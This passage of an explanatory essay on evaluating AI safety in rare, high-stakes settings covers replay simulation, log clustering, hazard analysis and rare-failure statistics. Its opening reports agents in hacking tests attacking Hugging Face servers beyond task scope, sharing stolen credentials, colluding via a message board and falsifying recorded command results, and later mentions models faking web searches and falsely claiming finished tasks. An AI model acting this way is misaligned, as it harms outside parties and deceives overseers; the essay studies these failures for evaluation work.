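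The timing suggests that the attack spread from agent to agent. Early on 11 July, one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and others reproduced the result and posted it on the board. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The share taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to more than 90%. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside the task's scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it."

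The agents also shared the means to misbehave. One found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. In a separate project, at least three agents seem to have worked out on their own how to falsify the recorded results of their commands. After another agent posted ready-made instructions, the number that had falsified results grew to at least 96. Most of them probably learned how from the board.

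A sudden rise in attacks doesn't prove that the agents changed one another's behaviour. News of the security hole gave hundreds of similar agents the same opportunity at the same time, and they may all have been ready to take it. METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to the model, 97 cited an interest in the scoring system, 25 cited an assignment from another agent, and 21 cited a wish to help other agents. An agent could give several reasons, and METR did not check the classifications in detail.

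There is also evidence that the agents would have found each other again if someone had separated them. The agent that started the main board did not know others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. OpenAI had erased an older board on 6 July, and the agents had a new one within two days. In its own hacking tests that month, the UK AI Security Institute also found an agent leaving public messages for others.

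The agents also shared the circumstances that led them to the board. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Training makes the two explanations harder to separate. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels to work together during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. Earlier agents could therefore influence later ones without leaving them a message, because their behavior helped shape the model the later agents ran on, and erasing the messages on the old board did not remove the habit.

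The copies probably shared a readiness to cheat and to look for help, while the particular plan to attack Hugging Face, and the means to carry it out, probably spread through the board. How much each factor contributed is unknown. METR studied only agents that had used the board, so it could not compare them with agents that had the same model and similar tasks but never found it. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts.

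According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI left the role of training out of the scope it agreed with METR, and only OpenAI's own report addresses it. METR also could not run new experiments on the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

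### What each explanation would mean for testing

The distinction matters because a test of isolated agents can detect a shared disposition but may miss spread entirely. Suppose that under a shared disposition, 90% of agents would attack even if alone. Under spread, suppose that only one agent in 1,000 would start an attack, but 90% of those in contact with an attacking agent would join in.

| | Shared disposition | Spread |
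|---|---|---|
| Chance that an isolated agent attacks | 90% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a test of 100 isolated agents finds no attack | Almost 0% | 90% |
| Expected attackers among 1,000 isolated agents | 900 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one of 1,000 connected agents starts an attack | Almost 100% | 63% |
| Expected attackers among 1,000 connected agents | 900 | About 570 |

If the agents all share a disposition to attack, an evaluator could find the problem by running a handful of them separately, and cutting their communications would not help. If the behavior instead spreads from agent to agent, 100 separate runs would probably all look safe. The evaluator would have to test agents in groups, and a group of 1,000 would count as closer to one trial than to 1,000 because its members influence one another. Cutting communications would then reduce the expected number of attackers from about 570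 to one.

An experiment could help distinguish a shared disposition to attack from attacking that spreads between agents. An evaluator would give copies of one model the same impossible tasks under three conditions: alone, with an empty message board, and with a board on which another agent reports a successful attack. The test would run on a closed network with imitation targets. Similar attack rates in all three conditions would suggest a shared disposition, while a much higher rate in the last would suggest spread.

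Copies of an AI model can all fail in the same way, which is another problem that epidemic models don't have. Care homes shared weaknesses, such as a lack of protective equipment, but somebody still had to bring the virus into each one. A fault in an AI model is present in every copy from the start. This can defeat the common safeguard of having a second system check the first. If two independent checkers each miss 5% of suicide threats, only 0.25% of threats will get past both. If the second checker is a copy that misses the same threats, 5% will get past both.

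### Protecting a setting or closing it

The premise that a high-risk setting needs its own protection holds only partly for AI. Care homes needed protective equipment and sick pay for their staff, which closing schools could not provide. OpenAI likewise cut its research systems' network access after the incident, a measure that would make little sense for a chatbot that searches the web. But it also plans to change how it trains its models, and the nearest equivalent to that in an epidemic is a vaccine. If training can remove a disposition that all copies of a model share, every copy of the new model will be safer in every setting.

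A developer can also close a setting, which is rarely possible with a nursing home. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, and it allowed other models to return depending on the particular job and its safeguards. An AI company can therefore keep a setting closed until somebody has tested it, an option that epidemic planners lacked.

Closing a setting works only if the developer can recognise it and block every route into it. On 5 July, OpenAI took the shared software service offline after agents had gained control of it. It blocked the routes they had used and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, but agents found another way through the next day. The developer of the chatbot in the running example could have it hand every crisis conversation to a person, but the chatbot would not hand over a conversation in which it missed a threat of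 suicide. The worst failures could therefore remain after the developer had supposedly closed the setting. A refusal also does harm if the person has nobody else to talk to.

### Questions an evaluator can take from the comparison

The epidemic models can help an evaluator decide what to ask about a test before relying on its result, but they don't provide an estimate of how much harm an AI system would do in a setting the test omitted.

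Evaluation data may omit some of the settings where a system runs. A benchmark built from customers' conversations would not include OpenAI's hacking tests, and neither would deployment simulation, which replays such conversations with a new model. To find these gaps, an evaluator needs a list of the places where the system runs, including the developer's own laboratories, to compare with the places the data came from.

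The evaluator has to decide whether to pool each setting in the data with the rest. Pooling is reasonable if failure rates and severity are similar across settings and the same model does best in each. It would be a mistake for the chatbot in the running example. Checking these conditions requires a separate sample from each setting, even if the evaluator combines the results later.

It also matters whether failures stay inside the setting, which depends on what the system can reach. An agent with access to outside computers can harm people who never use it, and agents that share storage can influence one another even if nobody gave them a way to communicate. The invented chatbot's conversations are separate, so a bad reply to one person in crisis won't cause a bad reply to another the same night. But if the developer used those conversations to train the next version, the failure could reach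 people who had never talked to the old version.

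## How can evaluators find the settings where failures cluster?

Evaluators can't sample a setting separately until someone has identified it. In the running example, the crisis setting was known from the start, but a developer with a million unsorted conversations would first have to discover it. Before launch, evaluators can look for such settings by studying how people will use the system. They can also search records of what the system has already done, but this can only find settings that appear in those records.

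### Starting from the work people do

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a process for deciding what an evaluation should measure in a particular workplace. A team talks to the people who will use, manage or be affected by an AI system, and reads documents such as policies and incident logs. It then turns people's concerns into things someone can observe.

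In the worked example, a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees is hiring Rail Operations Controllers, a safety-critical job, across 20 regions. It wants software that ranks the applicants and a chatbot that answers HR staff's questions about them.

The team starts from ordinary worries, such as over-reliance, where employees lean on the tool too much and lose their own skills. It then works out how this could happen. HR staff have many applications and little time, and they have begun to trust the top-ranked candidates by default. They use the chatbot for borderline or surprising candidates, so its summary may influence their view of the people whose applications need the most careful reading. The ranking may also reward the wrong skills for a job that consists largely of managing disruption.

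All this goes into a document called the Context Brief, which also lists what the team still needs to find out, such as how often staff override a ranking and in which direction, whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application, and whether anyone records the overrides. The brief separates questions that a computer test can answer from those that require watching people at work. The operator could test the ranking on old applications, but it would have to observe busy recruiters to learn how often they accept a bad ranking.

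The example identifies a setting, borderline candidates on busy days, where failures could be hidden by an average score for ranking accuracy. But the rail operator is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues say the process still needs to be tried in real deployments. They add that many organisations lack the necessary expertise and that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date. So there is no evidence yet that a team following the process would find more serious failures than an experienced manager working from scratch.

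### Hazard analysis, step by step

Safety engineers have a more structured method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or machine that should have kept a process safe gave the wrong instruction, gave the right one at the wrong time, or gave none. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to three AI systems in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), including a model under development in the Netherlands that warns clinicians when a premature baby may be developing sepsis.

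The analyst first lists the losses to prevent. For the sepsis model, these were a baby's death or injury, wasted time, damage to the physician's reputation and a breach of privacy. The analyst then names hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a loss, such as a clinician misdiagnosing the baby. The analyst also identifies the parts of the process that somebody can control, which here included collecting the data, building the model and using it on the ward.

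In the second step, evaluators draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, and what information comes back to them. The clinician normally decides on the diagnosis, using the alert as one piece of information. But if the hospital requires clinicians to act on every alert, the software in effect controls them, and the diagram has to change.

In the third step, the analyst considers how each control action could be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software built on machine learning, lists the possibilities: the action may be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or cut short. For the sepsis model, one control action is the timing of a blood test. In the last step, the analyst explains why the unsafe action might happen. The clinician may not understand what set off the alert, or the model's developers may have no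 contact with the people who collected its data.

Rismani and colleagues argue that an audit of the model alone could miss the misdiagnosis. The model's accuracy might be acceptable, but the baby could still be harmed if a clinician trusted an imperfect alert too much or misread it.

The same steps would work for the chatbot in the running example. Suppose it can hand a crisis conversation to a human counsellor. This handover is a control action, and it is unsafe if it doesn't happen, comes too late, or happens when no counsellor is on duty. The last case adds crisis conversations at three in the morning as a setting to test. An evaluator who read only the chatbot's replies could miss this setting, because the replies might be identical to those at noon.

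In Austin, a Waymo car passed a school bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The incident suggests that the approach can find important failures, because a control diagram would have included the assistant and an analyst would have had to consider a wrong answer. That is hindsight, though, and nobody knows whether an analyst working beforehand would have singled out school buses from everything else an assistant can get wrong.

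There is little direct evidence that the method works. Rismani's team checked its hazards against the literature and with specialists, which shows that the hazards were plausible. The team did not compare them with harm that later occurred or count the hazards that the analysis missed. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which surveys the method and proposes an extended version, likewise demonstrates that version on case studies. The results also depend on the analyst, who can leave people and institutions out of the diagram. Rismani and colleagues suggest comparing the lists produced by several analysts with different backgrounds.

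### Searching for groups of errors

If an evaluator already has a large set of graded answers, software can search it for groups of inputs on which the system often fails, called error slices. *HiBug2* (2025) describes how these methods developed for image models. Methods from 2022, such as Domino and Spotlight, turned each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. They looked for clusters with many errors, and a person or another model then described what the inputs in each cluster had in common. Later methods first labelled every input, for example by object or background, and then looked for labels with high error rates.

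Systems that generate text or images are harder to search because they have no fixed set of inputs. *FailureAtlas* (2025) addresses this for image generators by composing new prompts as the search proceeds, though every test image takes time and computing power. *ProbeLLM* (2026) does something similar for language models, starting from the questions in five existing datasets. It found more clusters of failures in models with higher error rates (correlation 0.864).

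Another project, *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), sorted the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets by type, such as leaving out a required detail or misunderstanding the question. A missing detail may spoil a dish when it is left out of a recipe, but it may kill a patient when it is left out of medical advice, so an evaluator would still have to find out in which settings each type of error occurs.

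Do such searches find groups that are really there? Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested this on datasets whose questions already had labels, so they knew the answer in advance. They used two measures:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

A group counted as a known failure if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least one in three answers was wrong. On 4,900 school mathematics problems covering 49 skills, GPT-4o had one such group, which contained 11.2% of its errors. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which together contained 37.6% of its errors.

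The researchers then ran four search methods without the labels. An AI model scored how well the methods' descriptions matched the known groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The simplest method, which gave GPT-4o all the failed questions and asked what they had in common, averaged between 2.86 and 4.47 depending on the model and dataset. A more elaborate method that clustered embeddings never scored above 3.25. At a score of 3, descriptions often left out key aspects and could mislead. The scores don't count false alarms, because the researchers had no automatic way to judge descriptions that matched none of the known groups.

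The choice of threshold matters even more when risk is concentrated. In the running example, the crisis setting has a coverage of 500 ÷ 1,490, or 34%. Its error ratio is 500 ÷ 9,500, or about 0.05, which is a tenth of the threshold. A search with that threshold would discard the group responsible for 98% of the harm. Stringham and colleagues say the threshold should depend on the use, and suggest that a ratio of 0.33 might deserve attention in medical diagnosis, but even that is more than six times the ratio in the crisis setting. Ranking groups by error ratio times severity would put the crisis setting first, but a search of the errors cannot measure severity.

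Someone also has to decide which errors belong together. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce that work for models that classify toxic comments. Their software selects the errors whose group membership is most uncertain, and a person decides whether each one belongs. On several groups, this gave competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels. But people had already defined those groups, and discovering one that nobody has thought of is harder.

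An accurate description can still be hard to apply. Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people a language model's failure patterns, and 18 of them became better at predicting its mistakes. But on questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they matched the questions to descriptions that didn't fit. An evaluator sorting conversations into settings could make the same mistake.

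### Grouping conversations without reading them

A developer can also search its usage logs for settings, even if it doesn't know where the failures are. Privacy is an obstacle, but *Clio* (2024) describes a system that analyses conversations with Anthropic's Claude without a person reading each one. A language model writes a short description of one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. The software converts the descriptions into embeddings and groups them with k-means, a standard clustering method. Another model then summarises each group, and the software arranges the groups in a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

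The size of each group gives an estimate of its exposure share, which most evaluators lack. Group size does not measure failures, so the developer still has to grade conversations from each group.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on this kind of system, explains that Clio removes groups with few conversations or few users, and gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example. In a run of 100,000 conversations, this threshold would remove any group below 0.05% of use. Self-harm made up about 0.05% of queries in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so a group of that size would have roughly an even chance of being removed. In the running example, the run would contain about 1,000 crisis conversations, well above the threshold, but the software would still delete all of them if it split them by subject into 25 groups of 40.

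A larger run helps, because 50 conversations are only 0.005% of a million. But even in a larger run, k-means puts every conversation into some group, so a few crisis conversations could end up in a big group about stress at work. The summary of that group would probably describe the majority.

Loosening the limit on group size would weaken the protection of users, which is already imperfect. *CLIOPATRA* shows that an attacker who adds specially written conversations to the logs can get details of someone else's conversation into a summary. *Urania* (2025) instead uses differential privacy, a formal guarantee that limits how much the published result can change when one conversation is added or removed. According to *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), *Urania* adds random noise to the size of each group before deciding whether to keep it, and builds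 the summaries from common keywords. Stronger privacy makes the rarest settings harder to see, because a result that barely depends on any one conversation can't depend much on a group of five either.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Clustering describes how people used the old model. Before a release, a developer also needs to know how the new one will behave in the same conversations. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for this, deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the procedure:

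1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, and use it to measure how often each one occurs. That rate is the forecast.
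5. After the release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Because the messages are a random sample, each setting appears in proportion to its use, at least within the traffic sampled. The developer doesn't have to guess these proportions or write test questions.

The simulated conversations also look real to the model, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The figure was 98.9% to 100% for ordinary benchmarks and safety tests.

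The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed or harmful content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others involved dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. An AI grader judged only the last reply in each conversation.

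### How good were the forecasts?

According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether simulation could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. Over all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

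Thirteen cases is a small sample, and extremism accounts for much of the gap. The difficult prompts produced no extremist content from any of the models, so they predicted no change in all three extremism cases, which the researchers counted as misses. Without extremism, the score is 9 out of 10, against 7 out of 10 for the difficult prompts. The misses fairly count against the difficult prompts, since a test that always returns zero gives no warning. But they show that the prompts were insensitive to one kind of content rather than generally no better than chance.

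The researchers preregistered the prediction that simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The prediction failed because simulation's average score was no better (p = 0.66), although it was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

Williams and colleagues point out that many of the rates were similar for the two models, which favours a forecast of no change. Where the rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 cases, but in only 3 of the 9 where it moved less. That is a reasonable defence, since a developer most needs warning of large changes. But nobody knows before the release which rates will change a lot, so a developer can't tell which forecasts to believe.

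The team registered a first set of forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, the team improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, before any of its members had looked at the results.

The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The rate predicted from simulation for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given 11.0, too low by a factor of about 3. The researchers attribute the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. They replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations to separate this error from the error caused by changes in what users asked, which alone never exceeded a factor of about 2.5. If they are right,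 better engineering would remove most of the largest errors.

Another inaccurate forecast, for encouraging harmful emotional dependence, is closer to the crisis setting. It was 10.6 per 100,000, and the real rate was 32.1. For unsafe help with self-harm, the forecast was 5.5 and the real rate was 3.7.

Even a perfect forecast of this type would not show that failures cluster. The rate of 3.7 per 100,000 covers all the traffic in the sample, so it is the exposure share multiplied by the failure rate. It could come from a setting with 1% of the use and a failure rate of 0.37%, or from one with 0.05% of the use and a failure rate of 7.4%. To distinguish these cases, the developer would also have to sort the replayed conversations by setting, which it could do with the clustering methods above.

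### Can outsiders do the same?

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a set of a million conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. Using WildChat, they picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

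In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common misbehaviours from very rare ones, but hardly enough to base a release decision on. The replay did reproduce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, even though the original conversations dated from 2023 and 2024, before that model existed.

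The errors also clustered in the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background, where they were about 37 times as large as in the rest. WildChat contains little agentic use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and replaying WildChat would give evaluators few chances to detect this. People who have agreed to publish their conversations may also avoid the subjects they most want to keep private.

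### What replay leaves out

OpenAI says its experiments can't measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The crisis failures in the running example are much more common, at one in 2,000 conversations. But a disaster that happened once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million, so estimating such rates takes other methods.

The lowest rate that evaluators can rule out is higher for a misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. With about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only at rates above roughly one in 35,000, and only by assuming that their automatic search would find anything that appeared at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is one case, calculator hacking, which the search found in a simulation of GPT-5.1 after people already knew about it.

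A replay also can't include a feature that didn't exist when people wrote the messages. If the invented chatbot gained the ability to phone a relative, no old conversation would contain a user asking it to call, or asking it not to. And the new model writes only the final reply, while the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If the new model tended to make people dependent on it over fifty messages, the replay would show only the last step. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but they don't claim to have settled whether it helps.

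Then there is the traffic that the main study excluded:

- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies
- the API, through which other companies build their own products on OpenAI's models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- Temporary Chats
- conversations with file attachments
- OpenAI employees' conversations
- everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models

Some of these exclusions protect privacy, and attachments were excluded because of technical limits. Together, the exclusions remove whole settings from the sample, which would not include conversations on a crisis line that a charity built on the API or conversations in which a patient uploaded a scan.

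Temporary Chats may matter most for the crisis setting, because people could prefer them for subjects they don't want on record. Nobody has published figures, but suppose that 60% of the invented chatbot's crisis conversations and 10% of its ordinary ones took place in temporary chats. A replay without temporary chats would then show about 22 crisis failures per 100,000 conversations, when the real rate is 50.

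### Replaying coding agents

Williams and colleagues studied one of the excluded areas separately. They replayed the last part of about 120,000 Codex sessions with GPT-5.5 before OpenAI deployed that model internally. OpenAI employees had run the original sessions with GPT-5.4.

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because it edits files, runs programs and sends requests over the network, and those files and services have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another AI model simulate the response to each action. To make the responses realistic, they gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services.

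They then showed an AI judge pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated. The simulation fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without any of this help and 49.5% of the time with all of it. A judge that couldn't tell the difference would be fooled 50% of the time. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

These are good results for realism. They don't yet show that the method can forecast an agent's behaviour, because the published comparison with reality covers only GPT-5.4, and the team was trying to predict GPT-5.5. The sample was also limited to employees' coding sessions for which OpenAI had a full copy of the code, and it did not cover the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in a month later.

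### Which missing settings can each method reveal?

| Why the setting is missing | Context specification or hazard analysis | Error-group search | Log clustering | Deployment simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is in the data, but nobody has labelled it | If someone thinks of it | Yes, if the failures are graded and frequent enough | Yes, if the group is large enough | Only as part of an overall rate |
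| It is very rare | If someone thinks of it | Only if the data include several failures | Probably not | Not below about 1 in 200,000 messages |
| The logs exclude it | If someone thinks of it | Only with separate test data | No | No |
| It depends on a new feature | If someone thinks of it | Only with new test prompts | No | No |
| The harm depends on what people do with the output | Yes, this is what the methods are for | No | No | No |

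The methods in the first data column have the widest reach but the weakest evidence, because nobody has measured how often teams think of the right setting. A developer could start measuring this with little effort by having a team list the settings where it expects failures to cluster before anyone opens the logs. Somebody else would then compare the list with the groups that clustering finds and the failures in each. A dangerous group missing from the list would show what the team tends to overlook. If a setting was on the list but not in the logs, the developer would need to find out whether people don't use the system that way or whether the logs leave them out.

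## How many tests does a rare, high-stakes setting need?

Once a team has found a dangerous setting, the number of tests it needs to run there depends mainly on how low a failure rate it wants to establish. Better sampling can reduce that number, but only for the kinds of conversation the test includes, and only if somebody can tell a failure from a good answer.

### What a clean result rules out

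Suppose an evaluator runs n independent tests in a setting and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the system passes each test with probability 1 − p, so the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. By convention, evaluators rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper bound, which solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

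Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Its bound is slightly too high when there are very few tests. After ten clean tests with people in crisis, the exact bound is 26%. The chatbot in the running example fails 5% of the time in this setting, so it would pass ten tests in a row 60% of the time. It takes 59 clean tests to rule out a failure rate of 5%.

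An evaluator might want to show that the failure rate in the crisis setting is no higher than the 0.1% rate in ordinary use. This takes about 3,000 crisis tests with no failures. If the evaluator drew prompts in proportion to use, only one in 100 would come from the crisis setting, so the test would need about 300,000 prompts.

A chatbot has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. With a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the target, it would get through 3,000 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. With a rate of 0.01%, it would do so 74% of the time. The evaluator could allow one failure, but the bound would then be about 4.7/n, and the test would need about 4,700 conversations.

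Published safety tests often report no failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, point out that this does not mean the failure rate is zero. In one of their examples, a study found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.11%, or roughly one in 930.

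The rule assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble the conversations the evaluator wants to know about. If the evaluator collected 3,000 replies to the same message, the bound would apply only to that message. Three hundred messages, each reworded ten times, count as between 300 and 3,000 independent tests, depending on how similar the results are across rewordings of the same message.

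Testing more settings also makes it more likely that a system will pass in at least one of them by luck. Suppose a system has a failure rate of exactly 0.1% in each of 20 settings. It has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests in a given setting, but a 64% chance of doing so in at least one. To reduce that overall chance to about 5%, the evaluator would have to limit the chance in each setting to 0.25%, which takes about 6,000 tests per setting.

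### Giving each setting its own sample

In stratified testing, the evaluator samples each setting separately, then puts the measured failure rates into the harm formula to estimate expected harm per use.

The crisis setting no longer needs 300,000 prompts to supply 3,000 crisis conversations. But the evaluator has to decide how to divide the tests between settings. If a setting gets n tests and has a failure rate of p, it contributes this much to the variance of the estimate:

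(exposure share × severity)² × p × (1 − p) ÷ n

One more test in that setting lowers the variance by about this amount divided by n again. The best division is the one where an extra test would help equally in every setting, since otherwise the evaluator could do better by moving a test from one to another. Setting those gains equal and taking square roots gives:

number of tests, in proportion to: exposure share × severity × √(p × (1 − p))

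The last factor is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail test. This rule is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. In the running example, it gives:

| | Ordinary use | People in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure share × severity | 0.99 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of one test | 0.032 | 0.218 |
| Product | 0.031 | 0.218 |
| Share of tests | 13% | 87% |

About 87% of the tests go to a setting with 1% of the use. With 1,000 tests divided this way, the standard error of the estimated harm would be about 0.008 units per conversation, against a true value of 0.051. With 1,000 prompts drawn at random from all use, the standard error would be 0.071, larger than the true harm. The evaluator would need about 80,000 random prompts to match the precision of the stratified test.

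The best division depends on numbers that the evaluator may not know:

| Change to the running example | Share of tests for the crisis setting |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Crisis failure rate is 0.1% instead of 5% | 50% |
| Crisis severity is 6 instead of 100 | 29% |
| Crisis exposure share is 0.05% instead of 1% | 26% |

The failure rate is the hardest input to choose, because the test is meant to measure it. An evaluator could estimate it from a small pilot, but a pilot of 20 crisis conversations has a 36% chance of including no failures. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign the crisis setting no further tests. Using the pilot's upper bound on the failure rate, which would be 14% in that case, is safer. An evaluator who trusts none of the numbers can give both settings 500 tests, which in the running example raises the standard error only from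 0.008 to 0.010.

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of total harm, but the evaluator may want to show that every setting meets a limit. Even if the 874 crisis tests out of 1,000 found no failures, they would show only that the failure rate in that setting is below 0.34%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests in each setting, whatever its share of exposure.

### Making rare failures more common

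Drawing extra crisis conversations and then giving each one less weight is a simple form of importance sampling. Evaluators can apply the same idea to a model's replies. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a message that gets a safe reply 9,999 times may get a harmful one the next time. Instead of waiting for that reply, the evaluator samples from a stand-in model that fails more often and corrects for the difference:

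weight of a reply = its probability under the real model ÷ its probability under the stand-in

estimated failure rate = total weight of the harmful replies ÷ number of replies sampled

Suppose the stand-in produces 50 harmful replies out of 500, and each is 1,000 times as likely to come from the stand-in as from the real model. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 0.001, so their total weight is 0.05 and the estimated failure rate is 0.05 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, an evaluator who sampled 500 replies from the real model would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

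Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tried this on five fairly small open models. They first showed that one reply per request is not enough, by sampling 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 replies. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%.

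The researchers then compared importance sampling with those 10,000-reply counts. Most of its estimates were close to the counts, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. It also worked for two other faults, flattering the user and making things up, each tested with 20 innocent but leading questions. It saved the most samples where the fault was rarest.

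The comparison is weaker for the rarest failures. A message with a failure rate of one in 100,000 would usually produce no failures in 10,000 replies, and Angell and colleagues left out messages where the direct count was zero. They also tested only single messages and models that don't reason before answering. Extending the method to a long conversation would require simulating how the user responds.

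Rewording a request slightly also often changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. The researchers had a language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about making somebody feel inferior, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was about 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one message is therefore a poor guide to how the system will respond to people who ask the same thing in their own words.

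The stand-in also has to fail in the same ways as the real model. Reichherzer and colleagues tested a related method on 41 cases, mostly estimating how often models wrote insecure code, and 37 of their estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Reweighting worked well when the model had to complete one short expression, because there was only one way to fail. Longer pieces of code could go wrong in several ways, and the estimates were sometimes far off because the altered model did not always reproduce every kind of failure. A reply to a person in crisis can also fail in several ways, such as overlooking a threat of suicide, discouraging the person from seeking help or giving dangerous information. If the stand-in failed only by giving dangerous information, the evaluator would underestimate the total failure rate.

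Some estimators return zero for failures that do occur. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several methods on very small language models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the event often found none. Another method tended to overestimate the probability, but it did best when underestimates were penalised heavily. An evaluator who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a disaster might reasonably prefer that method.

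Angell and colleagues needed access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and companies rarely share these. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only prompts and replies. Their method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, if one prompt in ten gets a long reply, and one in ten of those prompts gets a very long reply, the chance of a very long reply is one in 100. They used it to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long replies, with as few as 200 tests.

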